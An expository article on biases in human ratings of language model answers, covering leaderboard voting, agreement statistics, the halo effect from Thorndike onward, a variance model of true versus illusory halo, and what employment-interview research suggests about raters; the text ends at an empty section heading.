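# Rater biases in human evaluation of language model outputs: halo effects and the pull of detail

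## What does a human rating of a model's answer measure?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. A human rating is a person's recorded judgement of that text: a score, a choice between two answers, or a mark against an error. The people who make these judgements, called raters, may be paid crowdworkers, specialists or ordinary users of a chatbot. Researchers use raters because most of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. A program can check a sum more easily than a product description or a summary of a news article.

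In 2026, people use these judgements to rank models, to train them and to support claims that they do professional-quality work. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote, and the votes determine a widely cited leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at more than 3 million votes by spring 2025. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use ratings to fit a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to score well on it. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experienced professionals compare models' work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. The graders judged 47.6% of the work from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that test, at least as good as the human's. Newer models have since replaced that one, but the measure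 is still used. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates economic value from the same win-or-tie rate, with language models as the judges.

### From prompt to score

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) studied how people rate model answers. The models they used are now outdated, but their procedure is still common. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress. Some versions were correct and others contained deliberate factual or language errors, and each was about 50 or 100 words long. They then recruited 377 crowdworkers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted only people with more than 5,000 finished assignments and a success rate of at least 99%.

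Each crowdworker saw a question with two answers side by side, without model names, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Crowdworkers had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a verdict. Twenty "experts" received the same instructions and took about 20 minutes to judge ten pairs. Each expert had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they were not necessarily specialists in the subject of the question.

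Two minutes is enough to read two short answers and form a view, but it leaves little time to look anything up. A crowdworker at home can still use a search engine, but a rating of "better" doesn't show whether they did. Wu and Aji concluded that human judges generally did not check facts thoroughly unless an error was glaring, though the experts were more diligent than the crowdworkers.

Other studies give raters far more information. The GDPval graders had the original request and its reference files, spent over an hour on the average comparison and wrote out their reasons. They were not told which model had produced what, but Patwardhan and colleagues concede that habits of style, such as OpenAI models' frequent use of em dashes, may have given some away. On Chatbot Arena, raters write the prompts themselves, so some will already know the right answer and others will have asked because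 they don't.

### Scores, error marks and choices

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected two common types of rating for the same outputs. One group of crowdworkers scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each of ten types of error was present, including refusal, repetition, self-contradiction and factual error. The researchers then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so an answer that contains a false statement can still get a respectable score.

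Another weakness of scores is that one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Pairwise preference avoids this by having the same person judge two answers to the same prompt at the same time and choose the better one. However, an answer can win even when both are bad. Partly for this reason, Chatbot Arena offers four options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad.

A heap of pairwise choices is not yet a ranking. Elo, a rating system familiar from chess, makes one by giving each model a number and predicting results from the difference between numbers:

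E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' current ratings, and E is A's expected score against B, where a win counts 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. In Wu and Aji's study, the crowd's votes gave a rating of 1091 to correct 100-word answers and 1025 to answers of the same length with several major factual errors. The difference of 66 points gives E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.165)), or about 0.59. Ties aside, the crowd should favour the correct answer over the badly wrong one about six times in ten. The experts' votes gave the same two kinds of answer ratings of 1162 and 892, which makes the expected score 0.83.

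After each comparison, the rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual result, E is the expected result, and K sets the size of the step. With the study's K of 32, a win in the crowd's example adds 13 points to the correct answer's rating and a loss subtracts 19. The order of the comparisons affects the final ratings, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in shuffled orders. Chatbot Arena has also used the Bradley–Terry model, which similarly predicts wins from differences in score but can fit all the scores at once.

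Either method reduces a model to a single number. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that the original paper on the platform, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), assumed one score per model without testing the assumption, and cites a later analysis that found Arena votes violate it overall. The number also leaves out voters' reasons for their choices.

### Agreement, luck and truth

Reliability is how consistently raters give the same output the same judgement. Validity is how closely ratings track the quality they are supposed to measure. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) summarises a finer distinction by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff between stability (a rater's agreement with their own earlier judgements), reproducibility (agreement between raters) and accuracy (closeness to a given standard).

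Agreement between raters is the easiest of these to measure, and the raw percentage flatters. Suppose that two raters each look for factual errors in the same 100 answers, with this result:

| | B marks an error | B marks no error |
|---|---|---|
| A marks an error | 4 | 6 |
| A marks no error | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 answers. But each of them flags only ten, and two people who flagged ten answers each at random would agree on about 82, because they would mostly coincide in saying "no error" (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck:

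kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of answers that the raters flag. Here p is 0.1, so chance agreement is only 0.18 and AC1 is 0.85.

The same two raters have 88% raw agreement, a kappa of 0.33 and an AC1 of 0.85. Kappa falls when one label is rare, even if the raters seldom differ, and AC1 corrects for that. In this example, though, AC1 looks too high to anyone who cares about the errors, because both raters flagged only four of the 16 answers that at least one of them flagged. The measures also diverge in real data. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of search over engineering documents, two pairs of raters had almost identical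 raw agreement, 76.7% and 77.2%, but kappas of 0.51 and 0.36.

The meaning of a published agreement figure for model answers therefore depends on the statistic used. Wu and Aji found a kappa of 0.08 between crowd and experts on 200 comparisons, which is barely above chance. Hosking and colleagues found an AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. The GDPval figure is a plain percentage, with graders agreeing with one another 71% of the time. Raters can also agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model answers, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967.

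None of these statistics compares ratings with the correct answer. One of GPT-4's deliberately flawed answers about stress recommended meditation "guided by a professional like John Zen", a made-up name. If five raters found that plausible and marked no error, they would agree perfectly and all be wrong. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues marked 300 examples themselves and found that crowdworkers had underestimated the rate of factual errors. They admit that they are not neutral judges of their own study, but their marks are the best available estimate of the true rate. Raters can also be consistent while misunderstanding the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person will give the same answer each time, so no test of consistency will reveal the misreading.

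Raters miss factual errors partly because checking facts takes effort. A rater can judge whether a sentence reads well from the sentence alone. To check John Zen, the rater has to notice that the name is a claim at all, leave the page, search, and decide whether finding nothing proves anything. Each added detail, such as the same answer's recommendation of ten hours' sleep, is another claim to check. Hosking and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.64 and 0.94 to this difference in effort, since a refusal is easy to see, while a factual error takes significantly more effort to find and raters look for shortcuts.

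Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) distinguish perception from performance in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*. They cite an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu, even though they were much faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu. A rating of a model's answer likewise records how the answer seemed to the rater. This is the right way to measure readability, but it is a poor substitute for checking factual correctness. Yet nine of the 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals used such rating scales to measure correctness and completeness.

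### The same rater, asked again

Even as a report of an impression, a rating can change when the same person is asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past queries, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is very small, but the pattern fits older research on recommender systems reviewed by Elangovan and colleagues. In one study, 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval, and middling ratings were less stable than extreme ones.

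Labelling studies on other kinds of text give similar numbers. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers repeat four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, after two weeks. The workers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier raters disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary items. The same team found only 56 papers that reported repeat measurements of this kind in a database of more than 80,000 papers on language processing.

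In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They were looking for inconsistencies, so this case is extreme and doesn't show how much ratings typically vary. It may also be unfair to call the rater careless, since it is hard to say what score that exchange should get.

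If this unsteadiness is random noise, averaging many ratings removes most of it. Suppose raters on a 1-to-5 scale scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The average of four ratings then has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of 100 ratings has one of 0.1. Now suppose that all the raters also add half a point to any answer that sounds confident. Averaging doesn't reduce this systematic bias, so the average of 100 ratings for such an answer is still half a point too high, though its small margin of error makes it look accurate.

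Some of what looks like noise in ratings is systematic. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so their ratings were not cancelling out. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a model trained on the data.

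Raters' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of these votes on average, and its share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, as far as network addresses can identify them. Over 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to trust comparisons across time more than absolute verdicts. That seems right as far as drift is concerned, but the flat share doesn't show that the comparisons were sound to begin with, because a preference for long answers that all voters shared throughout the period would also leave it flat.

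## What is the halo effect, and how is it told apart from qualities that truly go together?

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression, or of one salient quality, on judgements of other qualities. A rater who enjoys reading an answer may also rate it higher for accuracy without checking its claims. Many raters could come to share a bias this way. Psychologists have studied the effect for over a century, mostly in ratings of soldiers, employees and teachers. Their main difficulty has been that good qualities often do go together, so a supervisor who rates an employee as both clever and reliable may be right.

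### Thorndike's officers

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the effect its name. In 1915 he had noticed that ratings of industrial employees on different traits rose and fell together. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, Thorndike (1920) reported the same pattern in ratings that army officers gave their men. The officers marked each man separately on physique, intelligence, leadership, personal qualities such as loyalty and industry, and general value to the service. In a review of research on rating errors, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) treat Thorndike's study as the landmark, though they note that others had described the phenomenon earlier.

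Thorndike's evidence consists of correlations. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of marks are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives the correlations for one officer who rated 137 aviation cadets. His marks for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. For three other officers, marks for physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike called the correlations "too high and too even".

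The evenness of the correlations is suspicious because real qualities should go together to different degrees. One would expect a cadet's intelligence to correlate more strongly with leadership than with physique, but if a single impression influences all the marks, it will raise every correlation by a similar amount.

To call a correlation too high, one has to know how high it should be. Thorndike had to estimate this from general knowledge. He reasoned that flying is a specialised skill, so its correlation with an officer's overall ability should be no more than about 0.40. In the ratings it was 0.67. His argument is sensible, but it depends on a guess about the true correlation, which is harder to make for other pairs of qualities. A strong physique may really have helped an officer to lead, in which case part of the 0.39 correlation between ratings of physique and leadership is not due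 to halo.

### The warm lecturer and the cold one

*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) shows how ratings of different qualities can correlate without a halo effect. For example, a football player might like hearty men and find brawny ones handsome, while a drama student likes witty men and finds lean ones handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likability will correlate with their own ratings of looks, even though neither judgement influenced the other. The two students may give their high marks to completely different men.

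An experiment can rule out a true link between qualities as the explanation by changing the overall impression and leaving the other qualities alone. Nisbett and Wilson filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent in English. He was friendly in one and said he enjoyed class discussion, but in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because "you can't trust them to do the reading". Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one interview and rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they would find his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

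The warm lecturer scored 5.48 for liking on an eight-point scale, and the cold one scored 3.18. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Viewers of the warm version split about evenly over his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold version's viewers found it irritating.

The instructor may have smiled more when he was playing the warm part. To check, the researchers showed the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. Silent films can't show whether his accent changed, though, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that he might conceivably have spoken less harshly in the warm role. The evidence is therefore firmest for his appearance.

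The students did not notice this. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold lecturer said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, which is roughly the opposite of what had happened. One student insisted that she had judged his looks before he began to talk. If raters of model answers are no better at observing themselves, asking them whether an answer's style affected their marks for accuracy will reveal little.

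Most earlier experiments had shown a weaker effect, in which people who saw only a photograph of an attractive stranger guessed that the stranger had a pleasant personality because they had little else to go on. Nisbett and Wilson's students could see and hear what they were rating, so their impression of the lecturer did more than fill a gap in their knowledge. However, the questionnaire asked how they would feel about his appearance if they took his course, and finding a likeable man's face more appealing isn't obviously a mistake. By contrast, whether a date or a drug dose in a model's answer is correct doesn't depend on how the reader feels about it.

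An experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974), which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer to rating model answers because people judged a piece of writing. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor.

### True and illusory halo

Ratings of different qualities can correlate because the qualities really go together (true halo) or because the rater's judgement adds correlation (illusory halo). The distinction dates back at least to Bingham's 1939 article *Halo, Invalid and Valid*. The term "illusory halo" comes from Cooper's review *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981), which later researchers cite for the view that a rater's overall impression strongly influences ratings of specific qualities. A table of ratings shows only the two kinds combined.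 *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* describes the same difficulty with consumers' opinions of products, where some "natural" correlation should appear even without a halo and is hard to separate from the rest.

A small model shows why. Suppose that a rater's mark for quality k of an answer is

rating of k = T_k + H + e_k

T_k is the answer's true standing on quality k. H is the rater's overall impression of the answer, which enters every mark they give it, and e_k is random error. All of these are independent. Let each true quality have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and let H and e_k have variances of 0.5 each. A rating is the sum of the three terms, so its variance is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Ratings of two different qualities share only H, so they correlate at 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. All of this correlation is illusory halo, since the true qualities are unrelated.

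If H is removed and the true qualities correlate at 0.375, a rating has a variance of 1.5, and two ratings again correlate at 0.375 / 1.5 = 0.25. This time the correlation is all true halo. Nobody could tell the two cases apart using the correlation alone.

A modest correlation between ratings doesn't prove that raters are free of halo either. If H is back in the model and the true qualities correlate at 0.8, the ratings correlate at (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. This is lower than the true correlation because random error weakens it more than the impression strengthens it. With these variances, ratings overstate the true correlation only when it is below 0.5.

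Real raters have behaved similarly. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), Murphy and Reynolds had people rate sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly the qualities were correlated. The raters overestimated the correlation only when the true one was small. The correlations between their ratings differed reliably from set to set only when the true correlations differed enormously, so the correlation between two ratings is a poor guide to how closely the qualities go together.

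The same problem affects evaluations that pool answers from strong and weak models. Stronger models may well write more clearly and make fewer mistakes. Scores for clarity and accuracy would then correlate even if every rater judged the two separately.

### Is a halo always a mistake?

By the 1990s some researchers doubted the idea of halo as an error. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, reviewed the view that had dominated most of the century, which held that halo error is common, has true and illusory parts, inflates correlations because a general evaluation influences specific judgements, and is harmful. They concluded that all the major elements of this view were "either wrong or problematic". They suggested a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research, partly because nobody had separated true from illusory halo in those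 measures.

Halo can make a rating more accurate. Suppose that two qualities correlate at 0.5, and that a rater can see the first perfectly but knows nothing about the second. If the rater gives both the same mark, the mark for the second quality will correlate at 0.5 with its true value, whereas a random mark would correlate at 0. The two marks correlate perfectly with each other, which is the maximum possible halo, yet the rater has made good use of the available evidence.

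How much it helps to judge a hidden quality by a visible one depends on how well the visible one predicts it. Clear, orderly prose about medicine may be a fair sign that a human writer knows some medicine. It is a weaker sign in a language model's answer, because a model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Elangovan and colleagues treat mistaking fluency for truth as a halo effect, and cite psychological research in which people more readily believed statements that were easy to process. The same research suggests that statements can seem truer when they come from native speakers than from people with a foreign accent.

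The 1993 criticism therefore applies most strongly to studies that only correlate ratings. It applies much less to experiments in which researchers change an answer's wording but not its facts. If accuracy ratings then rise, the rise is an error, because the accuracy hasn't changed.

### Private and shared impressions

In the model, adding raters helps more when each has their own H than when they all share one. Raters' impressions may differ because one is in a good mood, say, or another dislikes bullet points. But everyone who rates a language model's answer reads the same text, and if its polish pleases all of them, they share an impression.

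When two raters mark the same quality and their impressions are private, their marks have only the true quality in common, so they correlate at 1 / 2 = 0.50. If the raters share an impression, their marks also have H in common, and the correlation rises to (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. This makes the ratings look more reliable, but they are no more valid, because a single rating's correlation with the true quality is 1 / √2, or 0.71, in both cases.

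Averaging the marks of n raters reduces the effect of private impressions as well as random error, and the average's correlation with the truth is 1 / √(1 + 1/n). If the raters share an impression, averaging reduces only the random error, and the correlation is 1 / √(1.5 + 0.5/n).

| Number of raters | Correlation with the true quality: private impressions | Correlation with the true quality: shared impression |
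|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.82 |

A shared impression of this size limits validity to 1 / √1.5, or about 0.82, however many raters a study recruits. The illusory correlation between two unrelated qualities grows from 0.25 for a single rater towards 0.33 for a very large panel, because averaging removes the random error that had partly hidden it. If the impressions are private to each rater, the correlation instead falls towards zero as the panel grows, so averaging is a good remedy. Averaging several judges was already a proposed remedy for halo in the early 1920s, when Harold Rugg studied the army's ratings.

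### What survives correction in job ratings

Research on job performance provides the most evidence on how much of the correlation between ratings is real. Researchers usually remove the effect of a rater's private impressions by having a different person rate each quality. When one supervisor rates effort and another rates leadership, the two ratings can't both reflect the first supervisor's mood. If the qualities correlate more strongly when one person rates both, after allowing for random error, the difference is a measure of halo.

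Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, used 90 years of studies to separate real correlations between qualities from halo. They estimated that halo had inflated the correlations by 33% in supervisors' ratings and by 63% in colleagues' ratings. At those rates, two qualities with a real correlation of 0.50 would correlate at about 0.67 in supervisors' ratings and 0.82 in colleagues' ratings. But after they corrected for halo and three other sources of error, a general factor, meaning whatever all the rated qualities have in common, still accounted for 60% of the variance.

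Viswesvaran and Ones (2000) offered a plausible explanation for such a factor in an earlier review, *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*. They suggested that intelligence and conscientiousness help people with many parts of a job at once, but acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on what the factor means.

The 60% describes performance as it would appear without measurement error. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* gives the general factor's share in the same analysis as 27.4% when the correlations between raters are left uncorrected. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues analysed supervisors' ratings of two groups of 392 and 342 employees. General performance explained a little over 27% of the variance, and effects connected with the individual rater explained over 49%. The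 specific qualities the supervisors were supposed to distinguish explained between 1% and 11%.

Some of the 49% may not be error. One supervisor may see an employee with clients and another may see them organising deliveries, and the employee may really be better at one than the other. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) likewise argue that differences between groups of raters, such as bosses and colleagues, can be alternative perspectives on performance and not merely halo. This argument is weaker for model answers because every rater reads the same text, though raters may still want different things from it.

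The correction for halo in job ratings also misses impressions that raters share. If the whole office knows that an employee is charming, the charm can raise one supervisor's mark for effort and another's for leadership. In the model, marks for different qualities from different raters correlate at 0 when each rater's impression is private, but at 0.25 when the raters share one. An analyst would mistake that 0.25 for true halo. Some of the 60% could therefore come from a shared impression, and comparing raters cannot show how much.

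Figures for agreement between raters are ambiguous in the same way. The usual estimate of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of overall performance is 0.52. Jackson and colleagues cite a provisional figure of about 0.8 for studies in which two raters watch the same person at the same time in the same setting. Much of the increase probably comes from better information, since both raters have seen the same work, but some could come from a shared impression. Of the two arrangements, this one is closer to two people reading the same answer from a language model.

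### Predictions for model answers

The model has so far treated all qualities as equally easy to judge, although a factual error takes far more effort to spot than a refusal to answer. To represent a quality that is hard to check, suppose that only half of it gets through to the rater:

rating of k = 0.5 × T_k + H + e_k

The variance of a rating is now 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the impression makes up 40% of it, compared with 25% before. A single rating's correlation with the truth falls from 0.71 to 0.45. If the raters share the impression, averaging even an unlimited number of ratings can't raise that correlation above 0.58. Yet the agreement between any two raters is (0.25 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 0.60, higher than the 0.50 for an easily checked quality with private impressions, so a researcher who relied on agreement alone would choose the far less valid ratings.

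These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the variances for model answers in general. But experiments could test the model's predictions. If researchers polish an answer's prose without changing its claims, marks for accuracy should rise, and they should rise more for claims that are hard to check than for claims that are easy to check. Researchers could also show raters an answer that belongs to a different question and see whether marks for unrelated qualities fall. Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest that the halo effect will also change marks for easily checked qualities, since their students could clearly see the lecturer whose looks they rated. The results also suggest that telling raters to judge each quality separately may not help much, because people can't easily correct for an influence they don't notice.

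Comparing small and large panels is a further test of why polish raises marks for accuracy. If polish creates an impression that readers generally share, the rise should be about as large among a thousand raters as among ten. If the rise comes from the tastes of a few individuals, it should vary from one small panel to another and become more stable as the panels grow.

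## What does research on interviewers predict about people who rate models?

A job interviewer judges how good a person's answers are, much as a rater judges a model's. Psychologists have studied interviewers for about a century, and they can compare interviewers' ratings with how well the person later does the job, as well as with other ratings. Few studies of raters can make the first comparison.

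Impressions from interviews can be poor predictors of later performance. In 1979 a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the season, all of whom it had already rejected, largely because of impressions from interviews. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, report that after medical school and a further year of training, these students had done about as well as the ones the school had originally wanted.

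### Hearing the same interview

*Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 estimates of how closely interviewers agree, with a total sample of 32,428. The average reliability was 0.74 when interviewers assessed a candidate together on a panel and 0.44 when each held a separate interview.

Panel members agree more than interviewers who meet a candidate separately, partly because they all see her on the same occasion. If she has slept badly and stumbles over an easy question, everyone on the panel marks her down. An interviewer who meets her a week later may find her much sharper. Huffcutt and colleagues therefore warn employers against trusting reliability figures that leave out this variation.

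Judging from the two averages, about 44% of the variance in ratings reflects what different interviewers consistently see in the same candidate. Another 30% (the gap between 0.74 and 0.44) reflects things specific to one interview, and the remaining 26% is disagreement between people who heard the same answers. These shares are approximate because the averages come from different sets of studies.

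Raters who all read the same answer are like a panel of interviewers. Their agreement shows how consistently people judge that answer, but a language model usually gives a different answer if it gets the same prompt again. Researchers who want to know how good the model is should therefore collect several answers to each prompt, because adding raters doesn't help if the one answer they read is unusually good or bad for that model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are more like separate interviewers, because they each ask their own questions. They would probably agree less about a model even if they all judged carefully.

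Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) analyzed 111 reliability coefficients and found that asking every candidate the same questions mattered more to reliability when interviewers met candidates separately than when they sat on a panel. That makes sense, as panel members hear the same questions anyway. Raters who judge answers to a fixed set of prompts already get this benefit.

### A ceiling on validity

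Reliability limits how valid a rating can be. Suppose that a rating is the sum of two parts: T, which is whatever the raters consistently respond to, and random error. Reliability is T's share of the variance. The random part can't predict anything, so

validity = (correlation of T with the true quality) × √reliability

A correlation can't exceed 1, which gives the bound:

validity ≤ √reliability

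One interviewer's rating has a reliability of 0.44, so its correlation with the candidate's true quality can be no higher than √0.44, or about 0.66. Averaging four separate interviews would raise the reliability to about 0.76 and the ceiling to 0.87. A panel's reliability of 0.74 also seems to give a ceiling of 0.86, but this is too high if the employer wants to know about the candidate in general and not just how they performed in one interview.

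Conway and colleagues estimated upper limits on validity of 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones. If each limit is simply the square root of the interview's reliability, the reliabilities are about 0.45 and 0.12. An unstructured interview would then be a poor predictor even if the consistent part of interviewers' ratings measured exactly the right thing.

The bound only sets a maximum for validity. T can be anything that raters respond to consistently, including a shared impression. If every rater scored answers by counting the words, reliability would be 1, and validity would equal the correlation between length and quality.

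### The interviewees who answered at random

Dana and colleagues tested whether interviewers notice when the answers they get are meaningless. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade point average (GPA) for one semester. Before the prediction, the researchers also told the interviewers the student's earlier GPA and explained that this number alone was the best statistical predictor. Most of the interviewers then made a prediction for a second student from background information only.

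Some interviewers could ask whatever they liked. The others could ask only questions with two possible answers. For 26 of these restricted interviewers, the interviewee secretly began to answer at random after a break halfway through. The interviewee answered yes if the first letters of the last two words in the question came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. For example, "Do you often skip classes?" would get a no, while "Do you often miss classes?" would get a yes.

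None of the interviews broke down. On a four-point scale, interviewers who got random answers agreed slightly more strongly that the interview gave them valuable information (3.31) than those who got truthful answers to the same kind of question (3.00). The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that random answers had made anyone suspicious.

Dana and colleagues use the term "sensemaking" for people's ability to build a coherent story from almost anything an interviewee does. They describe a real candidate whom a panel admired for staying composed after arriving 25 minutes late. She had been given the wrong time and thought she was early. The panel never asked a question that could have revealed this, and could just as easily have concluded that she was arrogant.

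The interviews also seemed to make the predictions worse. Predictions correlated with the actual GPAs at 0.31 after an interview but at 0.61 without one. The earlier GPA alone correlated at 0.65, so the interviewers would have done better to rely only on that. The researchers attribute this to dilution, in which irrelevant information leads people to rely less on good information.

The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that people didn't notice. There were only seven semester GPAs to predict, from five interviewees. In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews in which the answers were either truthful or random throughout. Their predictions correlated with the outcome at 0.28 when they saw an interview and 0.26 when they didn't, so the recordings made little difference to accuracy. Earlier GPA was also a weaker predictor in this study, at 0.37, so there was less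 good information for the interviews to dilute.

Watching a recorded interview resembles rating a model's answer more closely than conducting an interview does, because the viewer can't ask questions. These viewers still found random interviews as informative as truthful ones. The researchers then told them that half of the recordings were random and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had seen a truthful interview, 29 recognised it, but 19 of the 32 (59%) who had seen a random one also called it truthful.

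In a third study, 57% of 169 students said they would rather predict from a random interview than from no interview. Raters may likewise feel they have learned something useful from a long answer when they haven't, so feeling well informed is a poor check on their ratings. The dilution result suggests that raters who already have good evidence, such as a reference answer or a software test result, may give it too little weight once they have also read a page of plausible explanation.

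### What structure adds

A structured interview follows rules set in advance about what to ask and how to score the replies. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated how well common hiring methods predict job performance and found that earlier estimates had been considerably too high. The same team's follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), put the validity of structured interviews at 0.42 and that of unstructured ones at 0.19. An influential 1998 summary had put them at 0.51 and 0.38.

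Much of the change concerns a correction for candidates who weren't hired. Employers usually hire people who did well on some test, so researchers see only a narrow range of scores, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. Analysts had estimated the size of this effect from studies of applicants and then applied that estimate to studies of existing employees, where the effect is usually small.

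How much better structured interviews are than unstructured ones is still open to dispute. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013), in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, cite a reanalysis that used a different correction and found validities of 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.41 for unstructured ones. They also cite signs that studies with disappointing results for structured interviews went unpublished. Later work by Sackett and colleagues gives good reason to distrust large corrections for range restriction, but changing that correction doesn't make up for the unpublished studies.

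Results also vary widely between workplaces. The estimates from Sackett and colleagues imply that about one structured interview in ten has a validity below 0.18. Structure helps on average, but an employer can't assume that a particular set of questions and scoring rules works.

In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) list 15 components of interview structure, such as asking everyone the same questions, taking notes and training interviewers. The interviews in the research they reviewed typically used about six. Some of the clearest evidence concerns anchored rating scales, which describe or illustrate what each score means. In a meta-analysis of interviews about past behaviour, validity was 0.35 with these scales and 0.26 without them, and reliability was 0.77 with them and 0.73 without.

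The small gain in reliability can't account for the gain in validity. If more consistent scoring were the only benefit, validity should have risen only from 0.26 to 0.26 × √(0.77/0.73), or about 0.27. The rest of the gain may come from interviewers paying attention to the right things, as Levashina and colleagues suggest, though the studies with anchored scales may also have differed in other ways. So a written rubric for model evaluation could be worth having even if it barely changes how often raters agree.

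It is less clear whether raters should score each reply separately. Levashina and colleagues found that in studies before 1996, interviewers rated women and members of racial minorities about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than other applicants, but in later studies the gap nearly disappeared. Interviewers in the earlier studies had more often waited until the end to give their ratings. This comparison was post hoc, and much else changed over those years. Huffcutt (1992) found in his dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure*, that scoring candidates on several specified criteria worked better than either a single overall score or a score for each reply.

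Researchers agree more about how to combine scores. Huffcutt, in a dissertation, and Conway and colleagues, in their analysis, both favour combining them mechanically, for example by averaging. Conway and colleagues found no evidence that multiple ratings helped when interviewers combined them by judgement. If raters mark a model's answer for accuracy, clarity and completeness and then choose an overall score freely, their general impression can still influence the overall score.

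### Does a well-told example earn too much?

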